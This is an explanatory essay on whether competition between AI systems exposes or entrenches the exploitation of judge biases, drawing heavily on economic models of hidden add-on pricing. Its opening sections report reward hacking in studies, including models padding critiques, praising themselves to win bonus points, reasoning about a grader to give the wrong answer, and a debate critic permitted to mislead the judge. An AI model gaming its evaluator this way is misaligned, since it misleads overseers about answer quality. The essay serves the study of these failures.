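# Whether competition among AI systems corrects or entrenches the exploitation of evaluator biases

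## How AI systems are trained to win a judge's approval

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly by having a judge, either a person or another AI model, evaluate their answers. A training algorithm then makes the kinds of answers the judge approved more likely in future. Both kinds of judge make mistakes, some of them predictable. If a judge tends to prefer long, confident answers whether or not they are right, a system trained on its verdicts will come to give longer and more confident answers. A second system competing for the same judge's approval could point out that the first system's answer is padded and overconfident, or it could write an even longer and more confident one. Whether competition corrects or entrenches the judge's error depends on which strategy wins the judge's approval more often.

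*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, which are AI models that developers use to score answers. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Putting the hedge in front of the correct answer instead reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The effect of length varied between models. An older model favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised wordiness so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

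In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a rival model to criticise solutions to mathematics problems in front of an AI judge. In early runs without a word limit, the rival's critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias towards length.

### Training on verdicts

Developers usually train models on human judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Because the reward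 model replaces the human raters in this last step, the system is trained to satisfy whatever habits the raters showed in their comparisons, plus any mistakes the reward model has added.

In training on AI verdicts, a language model reads the answer and judges it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give two practical reasons for this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post that accompanies the DeepMind paper of the same name. First, most tasks have some "fuzzy" element that no program can check. For example, a program can run the tests on a piece of code, but it cannot easily assess whether the code will be maintainable. Second, a single attempt at a long task can contain millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than a person can read at the speed training requires. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use each generation of AI systems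 to judge the training of the next, which would often leave the judge weaker than the system it judges.

An evaluator bias is a predictable error by a judge, human or machine. Random errors tend to cancel out over many verdicts, but a model can learn to exploit consistent ones during training. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for consistent patterns in human ratings, using data from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, tracked the ratings at least as strongly as the researchers' text measures of the seven qualities did. This does not prove that the raters erred, since a longer answer may simply contain more, and the text measures were rough. Participants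 who highly valued a quality did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. But Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that raters prefer longer answers even when the quality is the same, and that their preference for their own opinions trains reward models to score flattery highly.

AI judges differ in their biases. Of the five in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three favoured answers that the researchers had padded, one leaned toward the shorter version and one was close to neutral. A preference for long, confident answers is therefore common but not universal, and a system that benefits from its judge's bias has usually learned that particular judge's bias through training.

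### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is given, without doing the task better. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, Rogero (2026) traces it to the use of proxies. Developers who want helpful conversation measure user ratings, and developers who want working code measure passed tests. In one odd but harmless example, OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, but it happened to score answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures above comparable answers that did not. The models in training took to mentioning goblins, and so did further models that OpenAI fine-tuned on their outputs.

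Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put the idea into a formula. They write a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

and speak of reward hacking when training raises the average of the bias term while average true quality stalls or falls. Outside the laboratory nobody can observe the terms separately, so they planted a bias of their own. They trained a small language model on health questions and added half a point to the AI judge's score whenever an answer praised itself. The model learned to praise itself. On a health benchmark it ended at 36.1, against 47.4 for the same model after training without the bonus. It had scored 42.8 before either kind of training, so pursuit of the flawed reward left it worse than no training at all.

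A judge may have many such flaws, and training does not exploit them all at once. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied AI judges that would sometimes accept a lone "{" as the correct solution to a mathematics problem. Training first exploited the pattern with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produced it and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. A pattern that the model never produces earns no reward, even if the judge would always accept it. The same should apply to a rival that might expose the flaw, because training can strengthen the rival's argument only if the rival sometimes makes it and the judge sometimes accepts it.

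A system can learn to exploit its judge's biases without any notion of the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model represents what its grader rewards and acts on that. In the paper's example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray data beside the request indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and returns 4. A model that has only learned to pad its answers gets the reward without such reasoning. "Exploitation" here covers both behaviours and does not imply intent.

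Developers have made some headway against cheating in general, but training against an AI judge remains difficult. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley reported in December 2026 on findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Yet in every setup that Brown-Cohen and Kenton tried, a single system trained on an AI judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. They conjecture that, without a safeguard in the training process, strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, and they propose adding an opponent as that safeguard.

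### Debate as a training game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system won, perhaps after being told to pick the one that said the most useful true thing. Training pushes each system to maximise its probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

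"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with the question of where to go on vacation. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped at any of these points, the judge might have been confident and wrong. The judge doesn't have to consider every argument about every destination, because each system has a reason to raise whichever fact most damages the other's case.

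Complexity theory makes the hope more precise. Let *H* be the judge and *q* the question, and let *H* = 1 mean that the judge accepts the answer. A single system only has to find an answer *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, and an answer with a well-hidden flaw will do. Once an opponent can reply, the system needs an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every possible reply *y*, including one that points out the flaw. Further rounds extend this stricter test to harder questions. But *y* can also be misleading, and if some misleading reply reliably fools the judge, good answers fail along with bad ones. Irving and colleagues' case depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

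Kenton and colleagues used a version in which only one side answers the question. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and writes a critique. A frozen judge, which the developers do not update while the other systems train, reads both and votes eight times on whether the proposer's answer is correct. If a fraction *r* of the votes goes to the proposer, the proposer's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*, before any penalties for breaking the rules on length or format. These rewards always add up to one, so the game is constant-sum. A longer version gives the proposer a rebuttal. The same model plays both roles under different prompts and improves at both. Because the judge is frozen, a critique can change its verdict on the current case but does not change its leanings in later cases.

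After training, developers usually keep only the proposer's first answer. Debate is used during training to change which first answers earn a reward. If it works, the proposer learns to give answers that would survive a critique, so developers do not need to run one for every user. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore mostly do not mind what the critic does. They compare it to a "highly motivated defense attorney" who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth, and they accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's first answers are correct. A debate therefore has two kinds of accuracy. Answer accuracy is how often the proposer is right, and judge accuracy is how often the verdict is right. A critic that misleads the judge lowers judge accuracy but might still raise answer accuracy by training the proposer to answer more carefully.

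### Rivals who can answer each other, and rivals who cannot

In debate, the critic sees the answer it opposes and addresses the judge before the verdict. Much of the competition among AI systems does not work this way. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, up to four models answered the same opening prompt and a participant rated each answer. The models competed for approval but could not comment on one another's answers.

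Something similar happens when a single model is trained. Lyu and colleagues used a common algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to one problem, eight in their runs, and the algorithm weights each answer by how its reward compares with the rest of the group. On a hard problem, an answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to receive any reward. The algorithm then reinforces that answer strongly because the honest failed attempts in the group scored low.

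When a judge compares two AI systems' answers side by side, a system can win by giving a better answer or by exploiting the judge's biases more skilfully. It might include a general warning against long-winded answers in its own, but it cannot show the judge where the other answer goes wrong. The rules of debate give each system a chance to do that, and advertising can give competing firms a similar chance in consumer markets.

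### The optimistic view from economics

Economists have asked a similar question about firms whose customers make mistakes. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson dispute the hopeful answer that a competitor will win a firm's customers by educating them. As sources for that answer, they cite Becker (1957) on the idea that competitive pressure may undermine exploitation, and quote Shapiro (1995) on how this would happen. Shapiro was writing about manufacturers that sell equipment cheaply and then charge heavily for what it needs to run.

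In an invented example of the mechanism, a printer costs $100 to make and sells for $70. Its owner later pays $80 for ink that cost $50 to supply, so the maker breaks even. The expensive ink also leads owners to print less than they would at a fair price, which is a waste that benefits nobody. A rival could charge $102 for the same printer, sell the ink at cost, and tell buyers to compare the totals. An owner who prints the same amount as before pays $2 more, but cheaper ink makes extra printing worthwhile. If the owner gains more than $2 from the extra printing, both owner and rival come out ahead, and the rival's profit comes from removing the waste. Shapiro concluded that manufacturers "have a direct incentive to eliminate even the small inefficiency" that poor information causes.

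The same argument can be applied to AI, with the judge as the customer and its verdict as the purchase. A proposer that gains from padding is like the printer maker that gains from ink the buyer forgot to price. The critic is like a rival that points this out in an advertisement, and it has a direct stake in the result because it receives every vote the proposer loses. Neither case requires goodwill or a wise regulator. The customer or judge can stay just as fallible in every other respect, as long as someone gains from pointing out the error and the customer or judge can follow the explanation.

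The argument also has the same weak point in both settings, the assumption that a rival profits from exposing an error. Gabaix and Laibson object that a firm may gain nothing by teaching a buyer to avoid a hidden charge, a result they call the curse of debiasing. And a rival that notices an error can always exploit it instead, as the DeepMind critic did when its critiques grew longer. Given a judge with a particular error and a rule that turns the judge's verdicts into rewards, under what conditions does a rival gain more by exposing the error than by exploiting it?

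## Why competing sellers may not reveal hidden prices

Gabaix and Laibson model a consumer market in which any firm can expose its rivals' hidden charges for free. The charges often stay hidden anyway, even under perfect competition, because a firm gains nothing by teaching its rivals' customers to avoid them. A buyer who has learned to avoid a hidden charge can stay with the firm that imposes it and still get the low headline price that the charge subsidizes.

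The model is about add-ons, optional extras that buyers pay for after the main purchase, such as hotel parking, printer ink or an overdraft. A firm *shrouds* an add-on price when it hides a price it could reveal at almost no cost. When Gabaix and Laibson wrote, finding the cost of printing on Hewlett-Packard's website took more clicks from a printer's home page than finding any other information about the printer.

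### The model

The game has three periods. In period 0, each firm sets prices for its main product and its add-on, and decides whether to shroud or advertise the add-on price.

In period 1, buyers choose a firm. *Sophisticated* buyers always take the add-on into account, and if its price is hidden, they work out what a firm in that position would charge. *Naive* buyers compare only the main prices unless a firm's advertising makes them notice the add-on. Buyers who expect a high add-on price can arrange in advance to do without the add-on, which takes effort *e*.

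In period 2, all customers see the add-on price, and those who have not arranged an alternative buy the add-on. Its price cannot exceed a maximum, *m*, because customers would leave, complain or find a last-minute way to avoid it, or because the law forbids charging more. Avoiding the add-on in advance costs *e*, which is less than *m*.

If any firm advertises its add-on price, a fraction λ of the naive buyers notice and from then on behave like sophisticated buyers towards every firm. The rest stay naive. Gabaix and Laibson look for equilibria, which are combinations of prices and disclosure choices that no firm can profitably abandon on its own.

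Their running example is a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Parking, phone calls and other add-ons cost the hotel nothing extra, and it can charge a guest up to $20 for them. A guest who plans ahead can do without them at a cost of $10 in inconvenience, for instance by taking a taxi instead of renting a car that needs parking. The hotels have no market power, so competition drives their profits to zero.

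If all guests were sophisticated, hiding the charge would not be profitable. Guests would assume that a hotel with a hidden price was charging the full $20, since it has no reason to charge less, and they would plan around it, which would bring the cost of a $100 room to $110. A rival could advertise a room at $90 with add-ons at $10, break even, and offer every guest a better deal. Economists had known the general form of this argument since the early 1980s. Rational buyers assume that an undisclosed price is a bad one, so any firm whose price is better than the worst possible will disclose it.

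Actual buyers do not always reason this way. *Behavioral Industrial Organization* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2018), a survey of research on firms and fallible consumers, describes Mathios's study of salad dressings. Before an American law made fat labels compulsory, many makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily, but the fat content of the unlabelled dressings still varied considerably. Shoppers bought less of the fattiest dressings once the law took effect, so they had evidently not treated a missing label as a warning.

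Gabaix and Laibson's main result, their Proposition 1, gives the share of naive buyers needed to keep prices hidden. If α is the naive share, shrouding is an equilibrium when

α > *e* / *m*.

Every firm then charges the maximum *m* for the add-on and, ignoring market power, sells the main product for α*m* less than it costs. If α is below the threshold, there is an equilibrium in which firms advertise the add-on at a price of *e* and sell the main product for *e* less than it costs. Market power raises the main price by the same amount in both cases, so hiding the add-on price does not raise the industry's profit. Competition returns all the add-on revenue to buyers through a lower main price, which every buyer gets, including those who avoid paying for the add-on.

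The threshold comes from a sophisticated buyer's choice between two firms. This buyer gets a discount of α*m* on the main product at a firm that shrouds, but spends *e* avoiding the add-on. An honest firm sells everything at cost, so the buyer gets no discount and makes no effort. The shrouding firm is the better deal whenever α*m* exceeds *e*. Oddly, this makes hidden charges more stable when they are easier to avoid. In the hotel example, the threshold is 10/20, or half the guests. If avoiding the add-ons took only $4 worth of effort, it would fall to a fifth.

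### The hotel example

Suppose first that all guests are naive and compare only room rates. Hotels then compete the rate down to $80 and recover the other $20 from add-ons. Each guest pays $100 in total, which is what the stay costs to provide.

Now a rival, which Gabaix and Laibson call Transparent, charges $100 with free add-ons and warns travellers about the extras at Hilton. Even if every traveller understands the warning, Transparent wins no business. An informed guest can pay Hilton $80 and avoid the extras with $10 of inconvenience, so Transparent would have to charge less than $90 for a room that costs $100 to provide. Its campaign would only teach Hilton's guests to save money at Hilton's expense.

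In *Shrouded Attributes*, lecture notes from Duke University, Sarver (2024) works through the same example with a mix of naive and sophisticated guests. If 75% are naive, a hotel collects an average of $15 per guest from add-ons, so the room rate is $85. Naive guests pay $105 in total. Sophisticated guests pay $85 and bear $10 of inconvenience, for a total of $95. An honest hotel charging $100 for everything attracts neither group, because naive guests see only the $85 room rate elsewhere and sophisticated guests know that they can do better than $100.

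At these prices, a hotel makes $5 on each naive guest and loses $15 on each sophisticated one. Teaching a naive guest to avoid the add-ons costs that guest's hotel $20 and, if the other prices don't change, saves the guest $10. A rival can't profit from teaching the guest either, because every hotel would then lose money on that guest. This is the curse of debiasing, which arises whenever removing a buyer's error makes the buyer less profitable to the firm that removes it.

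Hotels would like to turn sophisticated guests away but cannot identify them. A hotel that raised its room rate to deter them would also lose its naive guests, who choose by room rate alone. In Gabaix and Laibson's account, firms exploit naive buyers, while sophisticated buyers exploit the prices that firms designed for naive ones. Naive buyers pay for both, and only they would do better by changing their behaviour.

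The curse can also arise without any effort to avoid an add-on. A fund company that explained to investors that picking stocks does not work, and that fees are the main predictable influence on returns, would send them to index funds, which compete so hard on price that selling them earns little profit. The investors would be better off, but the company would lose its most profitable customers.

If few enough guests are naive, the honest hotel does win. Suppose only 25% are naive and hotels hide the add-on price. They would collect only $5 per guest from add-ons and would have to charge $95 for the room, so a sophisticated guest's total cost would be $105. Sarver shows that a hotel could advertise a room at $95 with add-ons at $9, undercut that total by a dollar and still make a profit. Competition then lowers the room rate to $90, with add-ons openly priced at $10, and everyone pays $100.

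Some guests may still ignore the add-on price after hotels have advertised it, but there are too few of them for a hotel to profit from exploiting them. If a hotel raised its add-on price to $20, at most a quarter of its guests would pay it. The hotel would then collect an average of at most $5 per guest, which is less than the $10 it could collect from every guest.

### Educating some buyers can hurt the rest

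When prices are hidden, the waste in this market comes from sophisticated guests going to trouble to avoid an add-on that costs the hotel nothing to provide. Gabaix and Laibson put the loss at (1 − α)*e* per buyer, which is $2.50 in the hotel example with 75% naive guests. This is much less than the $10 gap between what naive and sophisticated guests bear, so hidden prices here mainly move money from one group to the other. If the add-on does cost something to provide, the waste is smaller still, because guests who avoid it save the hotel money.

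The formula implies that educating naive buyers increases waste as long as prices stay hidden, because each buyer who becomes sophisticated starts making the wasteful effort. *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education* (Kosfeld and Schüwer, 2011) extends the model to include a regulator that educates some naive buyers before firms set their prices. The table below applies the paper's reasoning to the hotel example.

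| Naive share | Room rate | Add-on price | Naive guests pay | Sophisticated guests bear | Waste per guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $85 | $20, hidden | $105 | $95 | $2.50 |
| 60% | $88 | $20, hidden | $108 | $98 | $4.00 |
| 45% | $90 | $10, advertised | $100 | $100 | none |

Suppose a public campaign reaches a fifth of the naive guests, and the naive share falls from 75% to 60%. The newly educated guests gain $7 each, since their cost falls from $105 to $98. The room rate rises for everyone because fewer people pay for the add-ons that subsidise it. As a result, guests who were already sophisticated lose $3 each and so, less fairly, do the naive guests the campaign didn't reach. Their total losses exceed the gains of the newly educated.

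A larger campaign that brought the naive share below half would move the market to open pricing. The waste would disappear. Naive guests would pay $5 less than before the campaign, and sophisticated guests would pay $5 more because they would lose their subsidy.

To get that far from 75%, a campaign would have to educate more than a third of the naive guests. Kosfeld and Schüwer doubt regulators can count on such success. They cite an investment experiment in which more than 80% of participants failed to account for fees even when the researchers had made them plain. There may also be little public demand for a remedy. Following an argument by Kőszegi, Sarver points out that no buyers believe they are naive, so they all expect to gain from a system that transfers money from naive buyers to sophisticated ones.

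Kosfeld and Schüwer also ask what happens if firms can tell the two kinds of buyer apart. A bank, for example, might show its cheap funds only to customers with a finance degree. If firms could classify everyone perfectly, they would offer the add-on openly at *e* to sophisticated buyers and keep charging naive buyers a hidden *m*. Nobody would waste effort on avoidance, but the threshold would also disappear. Having many sophisticated buyers protects naive ones only when firms must set one price for both, so firms would now overcharge naive buyers however few they were. With 25% naive guests and perfect classification, the room would cost $87.50 and naive guests would pay $107.50, compared with $100 under open pricing.

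### Markets with two stable outcomes

Hidden pricing is an equilibrium when the naive share is above the threshold, but it may not be the only one. Suppose 75% of guests start out naive, but every hotel already advertises its add-ons at $10 and more than a third of the naive guests have noticed. Fewer than half of all guests are still naive, so a hotel that went back to charging $20 would lose more from guests who now avoid the add-ons than it gained from those who still overlook them. Open pricing is therefore stable. Hidden pricing would also be stable in the same market if no hotel had begun to advertise. Gabaix and Laibson state in a footnote that both equilibria exist when α is above the threshold and (1 − λ)α, the naive share that remains after advertising, is below it. If the remaining share is also above the threshold, and advertising costs a little, hidden pricing is the only symmetric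 equilibrium.

The open equilibrium, in which firms educate buyers about hidden prices, is fragile. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that a firm gains nothing by educating buyers if its rivals are already doing so, because the buyers will learn either way. If education is free, the firm may still take part. But in a related model they describe, any cost of education, however small, removes the open equilibrium whenever one with hidden prices exists.

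However, people in a laboratory did sometimes reach the shrouded equilibrium. In *Shrouding add-on information*, participants played the firms in a market where both equilibria existed. They shrouded prices often when two sellers competed, but not when four did. The condition α > *e*/*m* is therefore best read as the condition under which hidden prices can survive competition, though they won't necessarily appear whenever it holds.

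### Learning, forgetting and new charges

Buyers who pay a hidden charge find out about it, and many products give them repeated chances to do better. Gabaix and Laibson extend the model to cover this. Suppose each guest faces the add-on decision the same number of times, and naive guests pay the charge on the first few occasions before they learn to avoid it. Shrouding is then an equilibrium if

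α > (*e* / *m*) × (total occasions / occasions on which a naive buyer pays).

With ten occasions and the hotel's figures, the threshold rises from 50% to 62.5% if naive guests pay eight times before they learn. If they pay only four times, the threshold is 125%, which no market can meet, so the result no longer guarantees that hidden pricing can last. Guests who learn this quickly bring in too little add-on revenue to pay for the discount that attracts sophisticated buyers.

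It is less clear how fast real buyers learn. Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013), in *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, studied four million monthly card statements and found that fee payments fell by 75% over the first four years of an account. Cardholders who had just paid a fee were much less likely to pay one the next month, but each month after that they lost about 10% or more of what they had learned.

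Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, studied late-payment fees on about 243,000 newly opened British cards. Fees fell steeply there too, but the whole decline came from people who set up automatic payments after missing a due date. Those who kept paying by hand still incurred the fee in about 20% of months. A falling average can therefore conceal a group of customers who keep paying the fee, and in the model, the charge stays profitable only if such customers remain.

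Even when buyers learn about one hidden charge, Gabaix and Laibson expect firms to keep hiding others. They describe a life cycle in which firms hide a new add-on and price it far above cost, buyers gradually catch on, and its price falls. Meanwhile, new customers arrive who don't know about the add-on, old customers forget about it, and, most importantly in their view, firms invent new charges.

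Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016) work out in *Exploitative Innovation* when a firm would pay to invent a hidden price. Suppose a hotel with only naive guests finds a way to charge them another $10 that they will not foresee. If rivals cannot copy the idea, the hotel can set its room rate just below theirs, take the whole market and earn almost $10 per guest. If rivals can copy it at once, all hotels cut their room rates by $10 and the inventor gains nothing. The same calculation applies to an improvement that guests would value at $10, so competition in this setting rewards innovations that rivals cannot copy, whether they help guests or exploit them.

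This fits a printer maker that develops proprietary technology to keep out other brands' cartridges. It does not explain why banks and card issuers invent new fees that any competitor could copy within weeks. Heidhues and colleagues attribute these fees to a limit on how far firms can cut headline prices, a limit that the hotel example leaves out.

### When exposing the charge does pay

The curse of debiasing depends on educated buyers gaining something by staying with the firm that overcharges others. Without that gain, Shapiro's case for disclosure in the printer market is much stronger. In the earlier printer example, the honest rival could succeed because every owner bought the overpriced ink, so none of them enjoyed a cheap printer at the others' expense. If some owners could print at the office, they would get a $100 printer for $70 and avoid the ink, so they would have no reason to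 switch to the honest rival's $102 printer.

Gabaix and Laibson cover both situations with a version of the model in which buyers choose how much of the add-on to use. It assumes that advertising reaches every naive buyer, and hidden pricing survives when the following ratio is at least one:

subsidy that a sophisticated buyer receives from naive buyers / value lost because the high add-on price distorts a sophisticated buyer's choices.

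A seller can profit from attracting an educated buyer if the hidden charge was causing that buyer a loss greater than the subsidy it provided through discounts. In the hotel example with 75% naive guests, the ratio of subsidy to loss is 15/10, so the charge stays hidden. When all printer owners buy the same amount of ink, the subsidy is zero but they still lose by printing less, so the honest rival wins.

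The outcome is different if every guest, naive or not, must pay the $20 charge. Competition still pushes the room rate down to $80, but everybody pays $100, so nobody subsidises anybody else. Heidhues and Kőszegi call this result "safety in markets". Hotels still have no reason to reveal the charge, because an honest hotel could match the $100 total but not beat it. But guests pay no more than they would if they understood the full price, so the harm that Gabaix and Laibson derive from hidden prices does not occur.

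If a compulsory charge also creates waste, a rival can profit by exposing the charge. If collecting the $20 costs the hotel $3 in paperwork, competition settles the total at $103. A rival that explains the charge and offers an all-inclusive room at $102 then wins guests and makes $2 on each. Heidhues and Kőszegi formalize Shapiro's reasoning with essentially this argument.

Revealing a rival's hidden fee wins only buyers who would still want the product at its full price. A traveller who values a stay at $90 will book at an advertised $80 and end up paying $100. If a rival explained this, the traveller would stay at home. The rival could not win the booking by cutting its own price, because the room costs $100 to provide and the traveller would pay at most $90. When a product is worth less to buyers than it costs to make, revealing the full price ends sales for every seller, including the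 firm that reveals it.

*Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage* extends the model to firms that earn different amounts from their add-ons, and finds that one of them may gain by exposing the charges. Depending on the circumstances, this can be the firm that earns more from add-ons or the one that earns less. Gabaix and Laibson add that firms may advertise add-ons simply because buyers have different tastes and want to find the right one. Consumer magazines can also reveal charges, but those that make their money by selling advice have their own incentives. For instance, personal finance magazines tend to recommend active trading, which gives readers a reason to keep buying the magazine.

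In the model, a single firm can teach buyers about every competitor's charges at no cost. This favors disclosure, because a real warning may only make buyers suspicious of the firm that issues it. Heidhues and Kőszegi contrast this assumption with markets in which confusing pricing by one firm is enough to keep buyers confused about every firm's prices, and they know of no research on which assumption suits which market. The model also assumes that firms can cut the headline price as far as competition requires. If they cannot, hidden charges leave a profit on each customer, and exposing the charges to win customers can become worthwhile.

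## When more competitors end deception and when they do not

Some firms cannot cut their headline price far enough to give buyers back all the revenue from hidden charges. A bank that already charges nothing for an account would have to pay people to open one, and many of them would take the money and never use the account. *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets where the headline price cannot fall below some floor. In the basic model, adding competitors eventually ends deception if the product is worth more to buyers than it costs to make, but never does if the product is worth less than that.

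### The shrouding condition

Several firms sell the same product to naive buyers. Each sets an upfront price, which cannot go below a floor *f*, and a hidden price of up to *m*. Every buyer must pay the hidden price, whereas buyers in Gabaix and Laibson's model could avoid the add-on. Any firm can reveal all the hidden prices to all buyers for free. If none does, buyers compare only the upfront prices.

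Suppose every firm stays silent. Each charges the maximum hidden price, *m*, because buyers ignore it, and competition pushes the upfront price down to the floor, *f*. If a customer costs *c* to serve, a firm earns *f* + *m* − *c* on each one. A firm with market share *s* therefore earns *s*(*f* + *m* − *c*) per buyer in the market.

A firm that reveals the hidden prices can win every buyer, but informed buyers will not pay more in total than the product is worth to them, *v*. (Strictly, *v* is the value beyond what they would get from not buying.) The firm can therefore earn at most *v* − *c* per buyer, and it stays silent if

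*s* × (*f* + *m* − *c*) ≥ *v* − *c*.

Hidden prices can last if this *shrouding condition* holds for every firm. If it fails for even one firm, keeping prices hidden is not an equilibrium, so prices are open and competition brings the total price down to cost.

Suppose a product worth $12 to buyers costs $10 to supply, with a price floor of $9 and a hidden price of $6. Under deception, buyers pay $15 and firms earn $5 per customer. An honest firm could win the whole market, but it could charge at most $12 and earn $2 per customer. Two equal deceptive firms each serve half the market, earning an average of $2.50 per buyer in the whole market, so both stay silent. With three equal firms, that average falls to about $1.67, and each would earn more by telling the truth. The total price then falls to $10, and buyers who were losing $3 each gain $2.

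The firm with the smallest market share is the most likely to reveal the hidden prices. If two firms split the market 70 to 30, the smaller one earns $1.50 per buyer from deception and would rather reveal them. Deception can also survive among more firms when the product is worth less. If the product were worth only $10.60, honesty would earn at most 60 cents per buyer, and as many as eight equal firms could keep the prices hidden.

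If the product is worth $9, less than it costs to make, an honest firm would lose at least a dollar on every sale. Deception then survives no matter how many firms enter, and each buyer loses $6. Heidhues and colleagues call such a product *socially wasteful*. They conclude that if many firms enter an industry and still hide their prices, the product is probably wasteful. The corresponding contest between AI systems is one where a system could expose its rival's trick but has no better way to win.

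Deception also requires that buyers regret the purchase. If the product were worth $16, they would still want it after learning that it costs $15. Either of two equal firms could then reveal the prices, charge $14.99 and double its sales at almost the same profit per customer. The same happens if the hidden charge pays for something that buyers had not thought of but are glad to have.

These results assume that one firm can inform everyone for free, which Heidhues and colleagues call "unrealistically extreme" for most markets. Deception becomes more likely if revealing prices costs something or reaches only some buyers. The model also always has an open equilibrium, but it is fragile and less profitable for firms, so the paper treats deception as the more plausible outcome whenever the shrouding condition holds.

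### Where price floors come from

Without the floor, the number of firms would not matter. Competition would push the upfront price in the example down to $4, buyers would pay $10 in total, and no firm would earn anything by hiding or revealing the other $6.

Floors on the upfront price have several sources. American law forbids mutual funds to dilute existing investors' holdings in favour of new ones, and Heidhues and colleagues take this to mean that a fund cannot pay people to join. A credit card issuer that paid people to take its card would attract some who keep using another card. If a mortgage lender's initial payments looked too low, borrowers might suspect a catch. Hotels and printer makers may face no effective floor, because a room or a printer costs a good deal to supply and the upfront price can fall a long way before it reaches zero.

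The floor also changes the effect of a regulator's cap on hidden charges. Without a floor, firms would respond by raising the upfront price. With two equal firms and the floor at $9, a cap of $5.50 on the hidden price saves each buyer 50 cents, because competition still holds the upfront price at the floor. A cap of $4 would cut the total from $15 to $10, because deception would then earn each firm only $1.50 per buyer, and one of them would reveal the prices.

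### Informed buyers and better alternatives

Sophisticated buyers can help end deception if the product is worth more than it costs. In this model they see the hidden price but cannot avoid it, so they refuse to pay $15 for something worth $12. An honest firm could sell to both them and the naive buyers. With two equal firms, staying silent about the hidden price becomes unprofitable once more than a fifth of buyers are sophisticated. But if the product is wasteful, sophisticated buyers would not buy it at any price that covers its cost, so they give no firm a reason to be honest.

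A better product in the same market can remove this pressure too. Suppose the three firms in the example, which would have priced openly, can also sell an alternative with no hidden price. It is worth $13 and costs $10.50 to make, and competition holds its price at cost. Sophisticated buyers choose it and gain $2.50. Naive buyers choose the first product because it is worth $12 and seems to cost $9, so they expect to gain $3, but they lose $3 instead.

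If a firm now revealed the hidden price, naive buyers would switch to the alternative unless the firm offered the first product for $9.50, which is less than it costs to make. All three firms therefore keep the price hidden, and 300 firms would do the same. Before the alternative arrived, naive buyers would have gained $2 each under open pricing. The better product has left them $5 worse off by making the first one wasteful in comparison.

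Even a firm that sells mostly the better product has no reason to inform naive buyers unless it has some market power, because competition otherwise removes its profit on that product. Suppose one firm can make the better product for 40 cents less than anyone else, and so would earn 40 cents on each naive buyer it informed. If it has 5% of the deceptive market, it gives up only 25 cents per naive buyer by informing them, so it does, but with 10% it would give up 50 cents, so it stays silent. More competition can therefore reduce disclosure when it cuts the profit on the better product.

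Heidhues and colleagues apply this to mutual funds, assuming that naive investors notice the fee for joining a fund but overlook the annual management fee. Vanguard, which specialises in low-cost index funds, has spent decades explaining why fees matter. But its profit margins are thin, and in 1999 it spent only $8 million on advertising while managing $442 billion. Meanwhile, the number of actively managed funds in the United States grew from 426 in 1975 to 7,223 in 2012.

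The paper also treats the silence of active funds as evidence that they are inferior. If active funds were better than index funds after costs, a small one could cut its management fee slightly, explain why fees matter and attract investors from all the others. Some economists dispute that active funds are inferior. The inference also holds only if investors would understand and believe the explanation, because otherwise even a good fund would stay silent.

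### Why a firm might want rivals to copy a hidden charge

Deception about a worthwhile product lasts only while every firm earns enough from it, so each firm has a reason to keep its rivals' profits up. In *Exploitative Innovation*, Heidhues and colleagues use this to explain why firms invent hidden charges that anyone can copy.

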